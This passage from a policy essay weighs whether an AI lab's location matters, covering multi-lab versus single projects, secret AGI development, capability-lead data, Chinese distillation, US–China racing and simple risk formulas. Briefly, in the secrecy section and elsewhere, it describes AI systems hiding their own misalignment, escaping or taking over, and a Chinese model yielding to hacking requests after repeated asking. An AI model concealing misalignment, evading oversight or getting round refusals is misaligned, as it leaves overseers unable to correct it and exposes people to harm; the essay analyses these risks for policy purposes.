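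The same reader made a similar argument about loss of control. If each lab has a 5% chance of building a misaligned AI and one such AI is enough for a catastrophe, three labs have a combined risk of about 14%. This again assumes that the labs' risks are independent. If alignment is easy or impossible for everyone, the number of labs matters much less. The defender of several labs replied that one responsible lab could also improve everyone's chances, by sharing a method that worked or producing convincing evidence that ordinary training was dangerous. The reader doubted that companies would give such valuable discoveries to competitors. The defender later became more worried about racing, and guessed that two projects would be better than either one or six.

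Hadshar and Davidson's verdict depends on their estimate that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%, which is lower than many people in the field would put it. Someone who thinks the risk is 50% might reasonably accept more concentrated power in return for better security and a single project that could stop when its staff found a problem. But a single project might push China to speed up, and the United States would then face a greater risk of dictatorship without being any safer from misaligned AI.

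Hadshar and Davidson also reject the claim that the industry will shrink to one lab anyway. Training costs may drive some companies out of the market, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, there is room for at least two developers. Antitrust law discourages monopolies too. To stop one lab from pulling far ahead, the government could require it to sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model.

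### A project run by several democracies

The January 2026 note *AGI and World Government* gives more weight to the possibility that a single project pulls ahead anyway and becomes a world government in practice. A private company would be a poor choice for that role because its AI would by default answer to its chief executive or, at best, to its largest shareholders. Forethought therefore prefers a government-led project in this scenario, with several democracies sharing control so that the others could object if one became authoritarian.

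The countries would have fixed, weighted votes, because one vote per country would give small states far too much influence, and one vote per person would let a country gain power by creating millions of digital citizens. The arrangement would be temporary, with a date for renegotiation, as the international satellite organisation Intelsat once had. The coalition would share the benefits with countries outside it and credibly promise to respect their sovereignty.

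Forethought claims only that the prospect of an accidental world government makes these features more attractive, not that they are best overall. The proposal reduces the chance that one president or chief executive controls everything. But a vote would give Britain or France little protection if all the project's data centres and weights were in Virginia and the US government decided to lock its partners out. The partners would be safer if they held something the Americans needed, such as some of the computers or part of the chip supply chain. Forethought's note mentions chips mainly as a source of strength for the whole coalition, but they could also protect its members from one another.

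### Why secrecy makes both dangers worse

Having several competing labs would do little to disperse power if one of them built AGI in secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, expects a lab to try this. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he estimated in April 2025 that labs typically announced a new capability three to nine months after it first appeared internally. He thinks a lab with AGI would wait longer because its leaders would fear a public backlash, competitors and a government order to stop. Meanwhile, the lab would use the system to build better ones. Automation would make the secret easier to keep, because fewer people would have to work on the project.

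Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for making sure the AI was trustworthy. An even smaller group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo is especially worried about faults that lead a system to hide its own misalignment. Once the AI is more capable than its makers and has access to their computers, one such fault could be catastrophic. Outside researchers might find it, but each of them could also leak the secret, so the project would invite very few. He thinks the most likely outcome is a misaligned superhuman AI that its makers believe is safe.

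If the small group controlling an AI were right about its safety, they could tell it to help them take over the country. They might start with a smaller request. Kokotajlo imagines leaders who have taken reckless risks, fear that they will end up in court if they give up power, and ask the AI how to avoid this. None of them set out to become a dictator, which makes the scenario more believable than a planned coup.

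He also explains why a lab would want the president to know about the project. If the White House first heard of it from a whistleblower, it might shut the project down. If the lab's leaders had already told the president that they needed help to keep a dangerous technology away from China, the president would be more likely to treat the whistleblower as a traitor. The part of the government with the most power over the lab would then help keep its secret. A whistleblower could still go to Congress, the courts or the press, but the president could help discredit the story.

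Secrecy might not work against China. The Manhattan Project hid its purpose from most of Congress, partly for fear of losing its funding, but not from Soviet spies. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, Kokotajlo reports that security staff at major labs assume Chinese intelligence has probably already got in and could take what it wants. This is second-hand, but if they are right, secrecy mostly keeps information from Americans who could object. He also expects that one to five companies might each run a million copies of one to three of their best models, so that about ten AI "minds" would decide almost everything. The public would have a strong interest in knowing their values.

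Kokotajlo used to think openness would only make competitors race harder. He changed his mind because he came to believe they were already racing about as hard as they could. He wants labs to publish what their best internal models can do and why they consider them safe, give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access, and let employees criticise the safety case in public without asking permission. He does not want labs to publish their weights, which terrorists could use.

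The proposal would have drawbacks. Chinese spies may already know what an American lab can do, but its American competitors may not, and an announcement could make those competitors speed up. The company would also give up some commercial secrets, and the same few people would still make the final decisions. But those people would find it harder to ignore a danger that thousands of researchers had seen, or to use a system against a public that knew what it could do.

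### Would American institutions survive?

Defenders of a US location reply that few countries divide power as thoroughly as the United States. The states run elections and have their own police, courts and National Guard units. Federal judges can strike down the president's orders, the press publishes leaks, and several well-funded labs compete. A judge has already ruled for Anthropic in one of its cases against the Pentagon. Katzke and Futerman agree that an American-led world would be better than one led by China or Russia if the United States kept its present character.

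Even if that comparison is right, an American victory might not be safe. A 30% chance of permanent dictatorship is better than a 90% chance, but it is still terrible. People who say power would be less concentrated if the United States won are claiming that U is smaller than C. To show that U is small, they would also need to explain why American institutions would still work after AGI.

Courts, the press and state governments depend on people to check federal power. A court order stops an official only if someone is willing to enforce it against him. Reporters need sources, and an agency staffed mainly by AI would have few employees who could leak. Governors command their National Guard units until the president takes them into federal service, and even a unit that stayed loyal to its governor might lose to an automated army. Competition between labs disperses power only while no lab is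 far ahead, and the decisive American lead that some people support may put one lab far ahead of the others.

Some of these weaknesses look fixable. Congress could require government AI to obey court orders and keep records that judges and legislators can inspect. States could buy their own advanced AI to avoid depending on federal systems, and the military could use models from several suppliers and keep enough people in command to refuse an order. These safeguards would have to be in place before a president or a lab was strong enough to ignore them. Defenders of American institutions cannot assume that two centuries of experience with human officials will apply to AI systems doing the same jobs.

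Critics of a US location also have to compare it with the alternatives. British and Canadian institutions also depend on people who can refuse orders, and a British government with a large majority faces fewer formal obstacles than an American president does. The more specific objection is that nearly all the leading Western labs are under one president, who could pressure them all at once. Dispersing the labs among several democracies would make a coup harder, because the president would need other governments' help to control them, but it would also make a coordinated pause harder.

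## The case that one lab's location makes little difference

Moving a lab may not change anything important, such as who builds the most powerful AI or how carefully they do it, though all these arguments assume it would. Several American companies build models of nearly the same quality within weeks of each other, and Chinese companies follow within months, so one lab's departure might leave the others in about the same position.

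Location may matter least for loss of control, since a misaligned superintelligence would be equally dangerous whether it escaped from Virginia or Hangzhou. Labs and governments may still differ in how likely they are to let one escape.

### Who would fill the gap?

A lab's effect is the difference between the world with it and the world without it. The replaceability argument is that this difference may be much smaller than what the lab produces. If Anthropic closed, its engineers and customers could go to OpenAI or Google. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Our latest work* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Demand for AI chips exceeds supply, so the owners of the chips Anthropic uses could easily rent them to its competitors, which might then progress faster than they do now.

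Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that measure, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch counts 17 models that held the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The longest of those leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

Counting lead changes makes the companies look more interchangeable than they are. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the lead as changing hands 17 times, but the new leader can come from the same company as the old one. OpenAI's o1 replaced its o1-mini, for example, and the two together led for 194 days. Epoch also treats any higher score as a new leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error.

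A better test is to remove one company from the ranking. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had the top score, 161.3, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0. Epoch AI calculates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, removing OpenAI would have lowered the top score by about a week of progress, while removing Anthropic would not have lowered it.

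How far losing one lab would set back the public frontier depends on the month. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, Anthropic's best model in the index scored 156.3, which put it about four months of progress behind. Anthropic nearly closed that gap 47 days later. Losing OpenAI would therefore have set the frontier back noticeably, but only for about seven weeks, assuming Anthropic would have worked just as fast without OpenAI ahead of it.

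### How far behind is China?

Foreign competitors are only slightly further back. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download their weights, while the best American models are closed. Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones therefore roughly indicate how far China trails the United States.

| Who measured it | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general ability, 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |
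| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general ability, January–May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, a US government testing centre | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, general ability, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Two Chinese open models and the frontier, hacking, mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* | Open and closed models, hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

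The four-month figure uses a lenient definition of catching up. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the data. If the open model's main estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, the gap grows to six months. Epoch also suspects that both figures are too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed labs sometimes don't release their best models.

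AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that open models are getting closer to the frontier in hacking. Through most of 2025 they were 6 to 10 months behind. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best American models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got only as far as an American model almost seven months older.

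AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results. For example, AISI put DeepSeek's V4-Pro five months behind on the short hacking tasks, but CAISI put it about eight months behind on a broader set of tests. The results also do not predict whether Chinese models will match the large jump that two American models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

A model several months behind can still do a lot of damage. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks for more safety work because it considered the model so good at exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Epoch later found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. No government can recall a model's weights once a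 company has released them, so the company's location no longer gives any government much control over the model.

### Copying, hiring and theft

Some of what a lab discovers would reach its competitors wherever it was based. Researchers publish papers and change jobs, taking their ideas with them. It also helps competitors just to know that something is possible. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. By the end of January 2025, DeepSeek had a model, R1, that rivalled OpenAI's o1 at about a thirtieth of the price.

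American labs say that Chinese companies have also copied them on a large scale through distillation, or training on another model's answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*. MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

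OpenAI had made a similar complaint to a congressional committee on 12 February, describing DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American research, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. By September Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese labs. One Alibaba operation involved 151 million exchanges, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarizes another outlet's report. The National Security Agency and other US agencies made their own accusations against six Chinese companies that month.

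The accused companies have said little in public. DeepSeek had not commented on OpenAI's allegations by the time Liu (2026) reported on Anthropic's in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* Alibaba did not respond to the Chinese newspaper Global Times before it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). That article quotes Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He says that distillation is common throughout the industry and that Anthropic is trying to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic agrees that distillation is often legitimate, but objects to the fake accounts and to competitors copying Claude against its terms. American labs' complaints are awkward because the labs themselves face many accusations of training on other people's work without permission.

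Nobody outside these companies knows how much they gained from distillation. Anthropic says their progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but it also uses that claim to argue for export controls. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a company gained, because DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the February total and still built one of China's best models. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) attributes Z.ai's success more simply to the company's great skill and its work on this line of models since 2021.

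Either explanation weakens the case that one lab's location matters. If Chinese companies depend on copying, they can copy whichever American lab is left, and if they can manage without copying, they don't need any American lab. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, but that did not prevent the copying. A lab in London that sold its models online would have the same problem.

Stealing the weights would give China even more. Kokotajlo says security staff at the major labs assume Chinese intelligence has already got in. If they are right, a lab's location in the United States does little to keep China from getting its models.

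Safety measures do not spread as easily as capabilities. Anthropic warns that a distilled model may lack the original's safeguards. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but would usually do it if the testers asked a few more times. Leakage could therefore give other countries an American lab's capabilities without many of its safeguards.

### Putting numbers on it

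The earlier formula, R = qU + (1 − q)C, gives a sense of scale. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of being first, and the risk of catastrophe is 20% if it wins and 30% if China does. The overall risk is

0.80 × 20% + 0.20 × 30% = 22%.

If moving one lab cuts the American chance by two percentage points, the risk becomes

0.78 × 20% + 0.22 × 30% = 22.2%.

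The move adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk. If it also made both countries more careful, and so lowered the risk by one percentage point whoever won, that reduction would be five times as large as the increase. Someone who accepts these numbers should care much more about how a lab affects everybody's behaviour than about which country it helps.

Other inputs give different answers. The last column shows the change in overall risk, in percentage points, if U and C stay the same.

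| Assumption | Fall in US chance of winning | Risk if US wins (U) | Risk if China wins (C) | Change in overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2 points | 20% | 30% | +0.2 |
| Both winners equally dangerous | 2 points | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| American winner more dangerous | 2 points | 30% | 25% | −0.1 |
| Chinese winner far more dangerous | 2 points | 10% | 60% | +1.0 |
| Lab hard to replace | 15 points | 20% | 30% | +1.5 |
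| Hard to replace, and Chinese winner far more dangerous | 15 points | 10% | 60% | +7.5 |

A lab's location matters a great deal only if the lab is hard to replace or if a US victory and a Chinese victory would differ enormously. Any single American lab seems unlikely to be hard to replace today, given how close OpenAI and Anthropic are in capability. How much the two victories would differ depends mostly on how one compares Chinese and American rule.

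Even a 0.2-point increase in the risk of human extinction is not negligible, because it amounts to 16 million expected deaths among the about eight billion people alive. A better reason for indifference than the size of the change is that nobody can estimate U and C precisely enough to know whether the change is +0.2 or −0.1.

The replaceability argument also applies better to a lab that closes than to one that moves. A lab that moved to Canada and kept working might still be first, so the longer formula applies. Suppose the lab has a 20% chance of winning after the move, the other American labs have 58% and China has 22%. If a Canadian winner is as dangerous as an American one, the overall risk is again 22.2%. If it is five points safer, at 15%, the overall risk falls to 21.2%, and if it is five points more dangerous, the risk rises to 23.2%. Both changes are larger than the original 0.2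 points, and they come from giving a different government authority over a possible winner, not from China.

### Why one lab might still matter

A lab might be unusual in ways that a capability score does not measure. According to a participant in the discussion under *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win*, Ryan Greenblatt thinks a developer would have roughly an even chance of avoiding an AI takeover if it spent 5% more than short-term commercial interest would justify. A lab willing to do so could matter a great deal if it was first and its competitors would have spent nothing. It would lower U, which the first calculation held fixed.

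This is a good argument for wanting that lab to exist, but a weaker one for wanting it in San Francisco. The lab could spend the same money and publish its methods in London. It would have more trouble influencing the US government from there. Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon produced a ruling that could help protect other American suppliers from retaliation, and OpenAI, which had accepted the Pentagon's business, had no obvious reason to bring such a case. Congress would probably also listen less to a foreign company that asked for stricter rules. The effect of this influence on risk depends largely on whether the lab uses it to ask for caution or for help in beating China.

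The figures on leads may also be a poor guide to a period when AI does most AI research. If automation made progress ten times faster, a seven-week lead would equal 70 weeks of progress at today's rate. A lab with such a system might also keep it private, so competitors couldn't copy its answers and would have to steal the weights or make the same discoveries themselves. Epoch's and AISI's estimates come from a time when labs usually sold their best models soon after building them. If a lead of weeks could decide the race, it would matter which government had authority over the first lab to automate its research, even though nobody can predict which lab that will be.

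One departure could also lead to others. A lab that moved successfully would show its competitors that they could too, and some of their staff and investors might press them to follow. Any one company's departure would barely change the frontier, but several departures together would have a larger effect. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, the best American model in Epoch's June ranking would have been Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 155.1. The American lead over Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, which scored 153.2, would have shrunk from about seven months to less than two.

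Even a modest chance that other labs would follow makes the estimated increase in risk much larger. Suppose there is an 80% chance that only one lab leaves, which lowers the United States' chance of winning by two points, and a 20% chance that others follow, which lowers it by 20 points in total. The expected loss is then 5.6 points. With the original values of U and C, the overall risk rises by 0.56 points, nearly three times as much as before. As in the first example, this assumes that China gains everything the United States loses. If the departing labs kept working in allied countries, they would gain most of it instead.

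## Whether the United States and China are in fact racing

Most arguments about locating an AI lab in the United States assume that the United States and China are racing or soon will be. People use "race" for at least three contests. Chinese companies build models only months behind the best American ones, but that does not show what the Chinese government wants from them.

Companies and governments compete for market share, both in selling their models and in getting foreign countries to adopt their standards. Governments also want better AI than their rival's in industry, science and the armed forces. The most dangerous contest would be to build superintelligence as a decisive weapon.

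| Contest | What a government would probably do |
|---|---|
| Market share | Promote exports and its own standards, and encourage cheap or free models |
| General technological advantage | Fund chips and research, spread AI through industry and the army, and limit the rival's access to technology |
| Superintelligence as a decisive weapon | Give most of the country's chips to one or two projects, keep them secret, and get more chips from anywhere it could |

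Aschenbrenner's case for racing and the argument of *The Manhattan Trap* are both about superintelligence as a weapon. A race for such a weapon is hard to tell apart from a race for general advantage, because a government that wanted only a general advantage would also build data centres and hire researchers, and could later use them to develop the weapon.

### What the American government is after

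The 2024 congressional commission's recommendation of a Manhattan Project for AGI came closest to proposing a contest for a decisive weapon. But two years later, the leading American labs are still separate companies that sell their models to the public.

The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race* and wrote in it that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. That aim is market share and general advantage. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Ferguson (2026) finds the same aim in a legislative framework that the White House published in March 2026. The White House asked Congress to block state laws that would hinder "global AI dominance", and not to create a new federal AI regulator.

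Trump's own statements are more sweeping. Rendall and colleagues report that in September 2026 he declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States was leading China and would stay ahead. He did not explain what winning would mean. His use of the term "super intelligence" doesn't clarify it, because he now applies the term to all AI, including products that nobody would consider a decisive weapon.

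His decisions are better evidence. In May 2026 he was due to sign an order that would have let developers voluntarily submit advanced models for federal review before release. He postponed it, and according to Ferguson he told reporters that the United States was leading China and he did not want to get in the way of that. He signed a weaker version on 2 June. A government that weakens a voluntary precaution to protect its lead is racing in the sense that matters for safety, whatever it hopes to gain by winning.

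Yet the same administration has let Nvidia sell China its H200, a powerful AI chip one generation behind the company's best. A government that expected a decisive contest within a few years would be unlikely to let its rival buy such chips. Rendall and colleagues take these sales as a sign that the United States has not consistently been racing either.

On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Four days later Trump suggested that exporting advanced chips had been "destructive" because it helped other countries catch up, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*. But that same week he said that China might be able to buy Nvidia's better Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according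 to an aggregated news report, HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. This suggests that he wants the United States to stay a generation ahead and still sell chips, which fits a contest for general advantage better than a race to superintelligence.

### What the Chinese government is after

China's main AI policy, "AI Plus", aims to put AI to use throughout the economy. The targets that the State Council, China's cabinet, set in August 2025 are about adoption. It wants new kinds of smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

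Chinese officials measure progress the same way. At a press conference in early December 2026, the industry ministry reported that more than 30% of large industrial companies were using AI and that Chinese firms had developed over 400 models of humanoid robot, according to *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. The ministry valued the core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan, or about $179 billion. It also promised to focus on high-performance chips and fundamental algorithms, which would help in building superintelligence but are just as useful for robots and factories.

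Some Chinese companies have goals more ambitious than these plans. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI and that its problem was the American ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI would be only a step towards superintelligence. So at least two leading Chinese labs have roughly the same goal as OpenAI. Neither man was speaking for the government, though, and a company may talk about superintelligence to attract engineers and investors.

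Chinese spending does not look like a crash programme. By Stanford HAI's count, private investors put 23 times as much into American AI as into Chinese AI in 2025. This ratio exaggerates the difference in total spending because it leaves out state money and what companies like Alibaba spend on their own data centres. Bank of America estimated in 2025 that the Chinese government would invest about $56 billion in AI that year. Adding the $12.4 billion of Chinese private investment gives about $68 billion, still less than a quarter of the American private total. This sum is rough because the government figure covers buildings and equipment, while the private figure covers stakes in companies. The $56 billion is also less than a quarter of China's official defence budget, so the government could afford to spend much more if it believed its survival depended on superintelligence.

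### The chips China did not buy

Whether China buys H200 chips should be a good test of its intentions, because Chinese labs lack chips more than anything else. But China has ordered few of them. On 20 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a "paucity of orders" as the Chinese tried to build their own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought they were "probably many years behind" at this. Bessent has a political reason to play down sales to China, but American critics of those sales have also noticed that Beijing discourages them.

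If Chinese leaders expected superintelligence by 2028, keeping chip orders low would mean giving up computing power just when it mattered most. They seem to care more about not depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off. That priority makes sense in a competition lasting decades, but it would also make sense for a government that planned to race later and wanted to secure its chip supply first. The low orders are therefore better evidence about China's timetable than about its ultimate aims.

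They may not even show that Chinese labs lack interest in American chips. Labs can rent the chips in other countries, which is why the Commerce Department acted in November. American investigators have also been looking into alleged smuggling of chips better than the H200. The companies may want all the computing power they can get, while the government wants them to buy it from Huawei.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

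Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They point out that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls typical of the nuclear arms race, and that China is not talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it meant to reach superintelligence first. Chinese companies' habit of publishing model weights supports this conclusion, because a government that considered its best models the beginnings of a decisive weapon would probably not let companies release them for Americans to use.

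But publishing is easier for a country that is behind, and Beijing could forbid it at any time. There are also some signs of secrecy. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly out of fear that the researchers would reveal what they knew.

The evidence of military interest is stronger. The Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an enemy does, as Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, explains in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services, though he published no proof. But the Pentagon uses Claude for intelligence work too, and armies adopt any technology that helps them fight, so such use does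 not show that an AI model is a decisive weapon.

Espionage is just as ambiguous. If Chinese intelligence has broken into American labs, as Kokotajlo says the labs' security staff assume, it might be looking for a shortcut to superintelligence, or it might be spying as it has for years in aviation and semiconductors, where no decisive weapon was at stake. If China stole a system that automated AI research and then set up a large secret project to run it, ordinary industrial spying would be a much less plausible explanation.

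None of this rules out a secret project. A data centre built for AI Plus could also train a superintelligence, and the Chinese state could commandeer a private lab more easily than Washington could. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, observes in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is also close enough behind to believe it can catch up. So Rendall and colleagues' "not yet" seems right, but only for the present. China is competing for market share and general advantage. Public evidence that its government is pursuing superintelligence as a weapon is weak, and would probably stay weak for some time after such a project began.

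Ferguson thinks the superpowers are already in a race that they barely control. He wants a détente based on AI arms control. Rendall and colleagues favour similar remedies, though they disagree with him about whether the race has started.

### Did talk of a race create one?

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, blames Americans for much of the danger. In his 2025 essay for The Cairo Review, *A Costly Illusion of Control*, he traces it to researchers' early proposals to restrict computing power so that nobody could misuse advanced AI. In 2021 and 2022, officials and think tanks in Washington narrowed the goal to stopping China. The Biden administration introduced sweeping export controls on chips in October 2022 and extended them repeatedly. American labs and officials then began to say that the first country with AGI would gain a decisive advantage.

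Triolo calls the result "a self-fulfilling prophecy". The controls gave China a reason to develop its own chips and excluded it from much of the discussion of AI safety. Chinese leaders also learned from American talk of a decisive advantage how a hostile government might use AGI. Triolo thinks they know of this idea but have probably not worked out its implications. If they came to believe that AGI would give a decisive advantage, and thought American labs were close to building it, they might act against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the labs' chips, when they otherwise would not.

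Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, goes further in a 2026 book chapter that Rendall and colleagues quote. He concludes that the story that China is racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a separate paper he wrote with three co-authors, presents technology companies as power brokers between the two countries. Some of those companies may sincerely believe what they say about China, but others may be exaggerating, much as arms makers and generals exaggerated foreign threats in earlier periods, when they knew more than the public and gained from the alarm.

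AI companies gain from talk of a race. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that AI rules would let China achieve "global AI superiority", and had raised more than $125 million in a year, according to Ferguson. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called in August 2026 for measures that speed up American innovation and slow down rivals. Amodei's change of mind is harder to explain by money alone. He warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", but he now argues for keeping China behind. Triolo counts this against him. Amodei might answer that Chinese AI was much less of a threat in 2017, and that withholding chips is a way to avoid a close race.

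A motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false, and Triolo's history leaves out some Chinese ambitions that came first. Beijing set up a national semiconductor fund in 2014, eight years before the October 2022 controls. In 2017 it published a plan to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. American hostility probably made these programmes more urgent, but China already wanted a general technological advantage. American talk could add the belief that AI is a weapon only one country will get to use.

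People who think China would race anyway reply that Chinese leaders will form that belief themselves once they see what AI can do. Aschenbrenner and Gwern both expect this, though they disagree about racing. The Soviet bomb is a precedent. Stalin knew about the Manhattan Project from his spies, but he gave his own programme overwhelming priority only after the destruction of Hiroshima. On this account, restraint in what Americans say would achieve little, because Chinese leaders would come to the same belief by seeing the technology work.

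China's 2017 plan is a smaller example. It came after AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, beat one of the world's best Go players in March 2016. Some Chinese technologists compared AlphaGo's win to the shock that Sputnik gave the Americans. DeepMind was in London, though Google owned it. If its work could alarm Beijing from there, moving Anthropic to London might not make Anthropic's achievements much less alarming.

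The two sides disagree partly about timing. Chinese leaders might eventually race whatever Americans do, but American talk of a race might make them start several years earlier. That would leave less time for safety research and for working out how to verify an agreement. Such talk can also do harm in the United States even if China never responds, since fear of Chinese progress has already helped to weaken American precautions.

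### The US–China dialogue

In September 2026 the two governments began talking about AI more formally. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry announced on the 24th that they had held their first AI dialogue under their trade negotiations. (Officials from both countries had already met about AI in Geneva in May 2024, outside the trade talks.) Xi Jinping was in Washington that week for a summit with Trump. By the end of it they had agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

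The two governments described the agreement differently. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). It also claimed that both leaders had agreed to use that term (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry kept writing "AI" and said only that it respected the American wording (quoted in Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*). Two days later its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

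The talks are likely to cover some of the dangers people associate with a race. Bessent mentioned uncontrollable AI agents, and terrorists or other non-state groups obtaining cyber and biological weapons, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Before the November meetings, he said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought Trump felt free to talk because he was confident of being ahead. This somewhat supports the view that an American lead makes agreement easier. But Chan also considered an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", as The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported.

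Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. This is broader but less definite than the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. VOA notes that the new understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. In the Chinese account, Xi said more generally that the countries should ensure "AI remains under human control" (Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

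Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements also still did not identify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Triolo told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which reports to share. The leaders have another chance to settle these questions in December, when they are expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

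These talks are poor evidence that the countries are not racing. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and kept building missiles for more than two decades, and Bessent said that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. The talks do suggest that both governments see some dangers they would rather avoid together. A working channel could also keep China from mistaking a runaway American AI agent in a Chinese network for a deliberate attack, which might prevent a war even during a race.

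### Why it matters for a lab's location

A lab's presence in the United States can provoke a race only if China's decision is still open. Let a be the chance that China races for superintelligence if the lab is in San Francisco, b the chance if the lab is somewhere less threatening, and D the risk that a Chinese race adds. The location then adds

(a − b)D

to the risk of catastrophe by provoking China. If China will race regardless, a and b are both 1 and the result is zero. It is also zero if China will never race.

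niplav assumed that racing would raise the risk from a Chinese project from 15% to 20%, so take five percentage points for D. If moving one lab lowered the chance of a Chinese race from 50% to 48%, the overall risk would fall by 0.1 points. In an earlier example, the same kind of move raised the risk by 0.2 points because it made an American victory less likely. To cancel that increase, the move would have to lower the chance of a Chinese race by four points, to 46%. Someone who thinks a race adds 20 points of risk would need a reduction of only one point.

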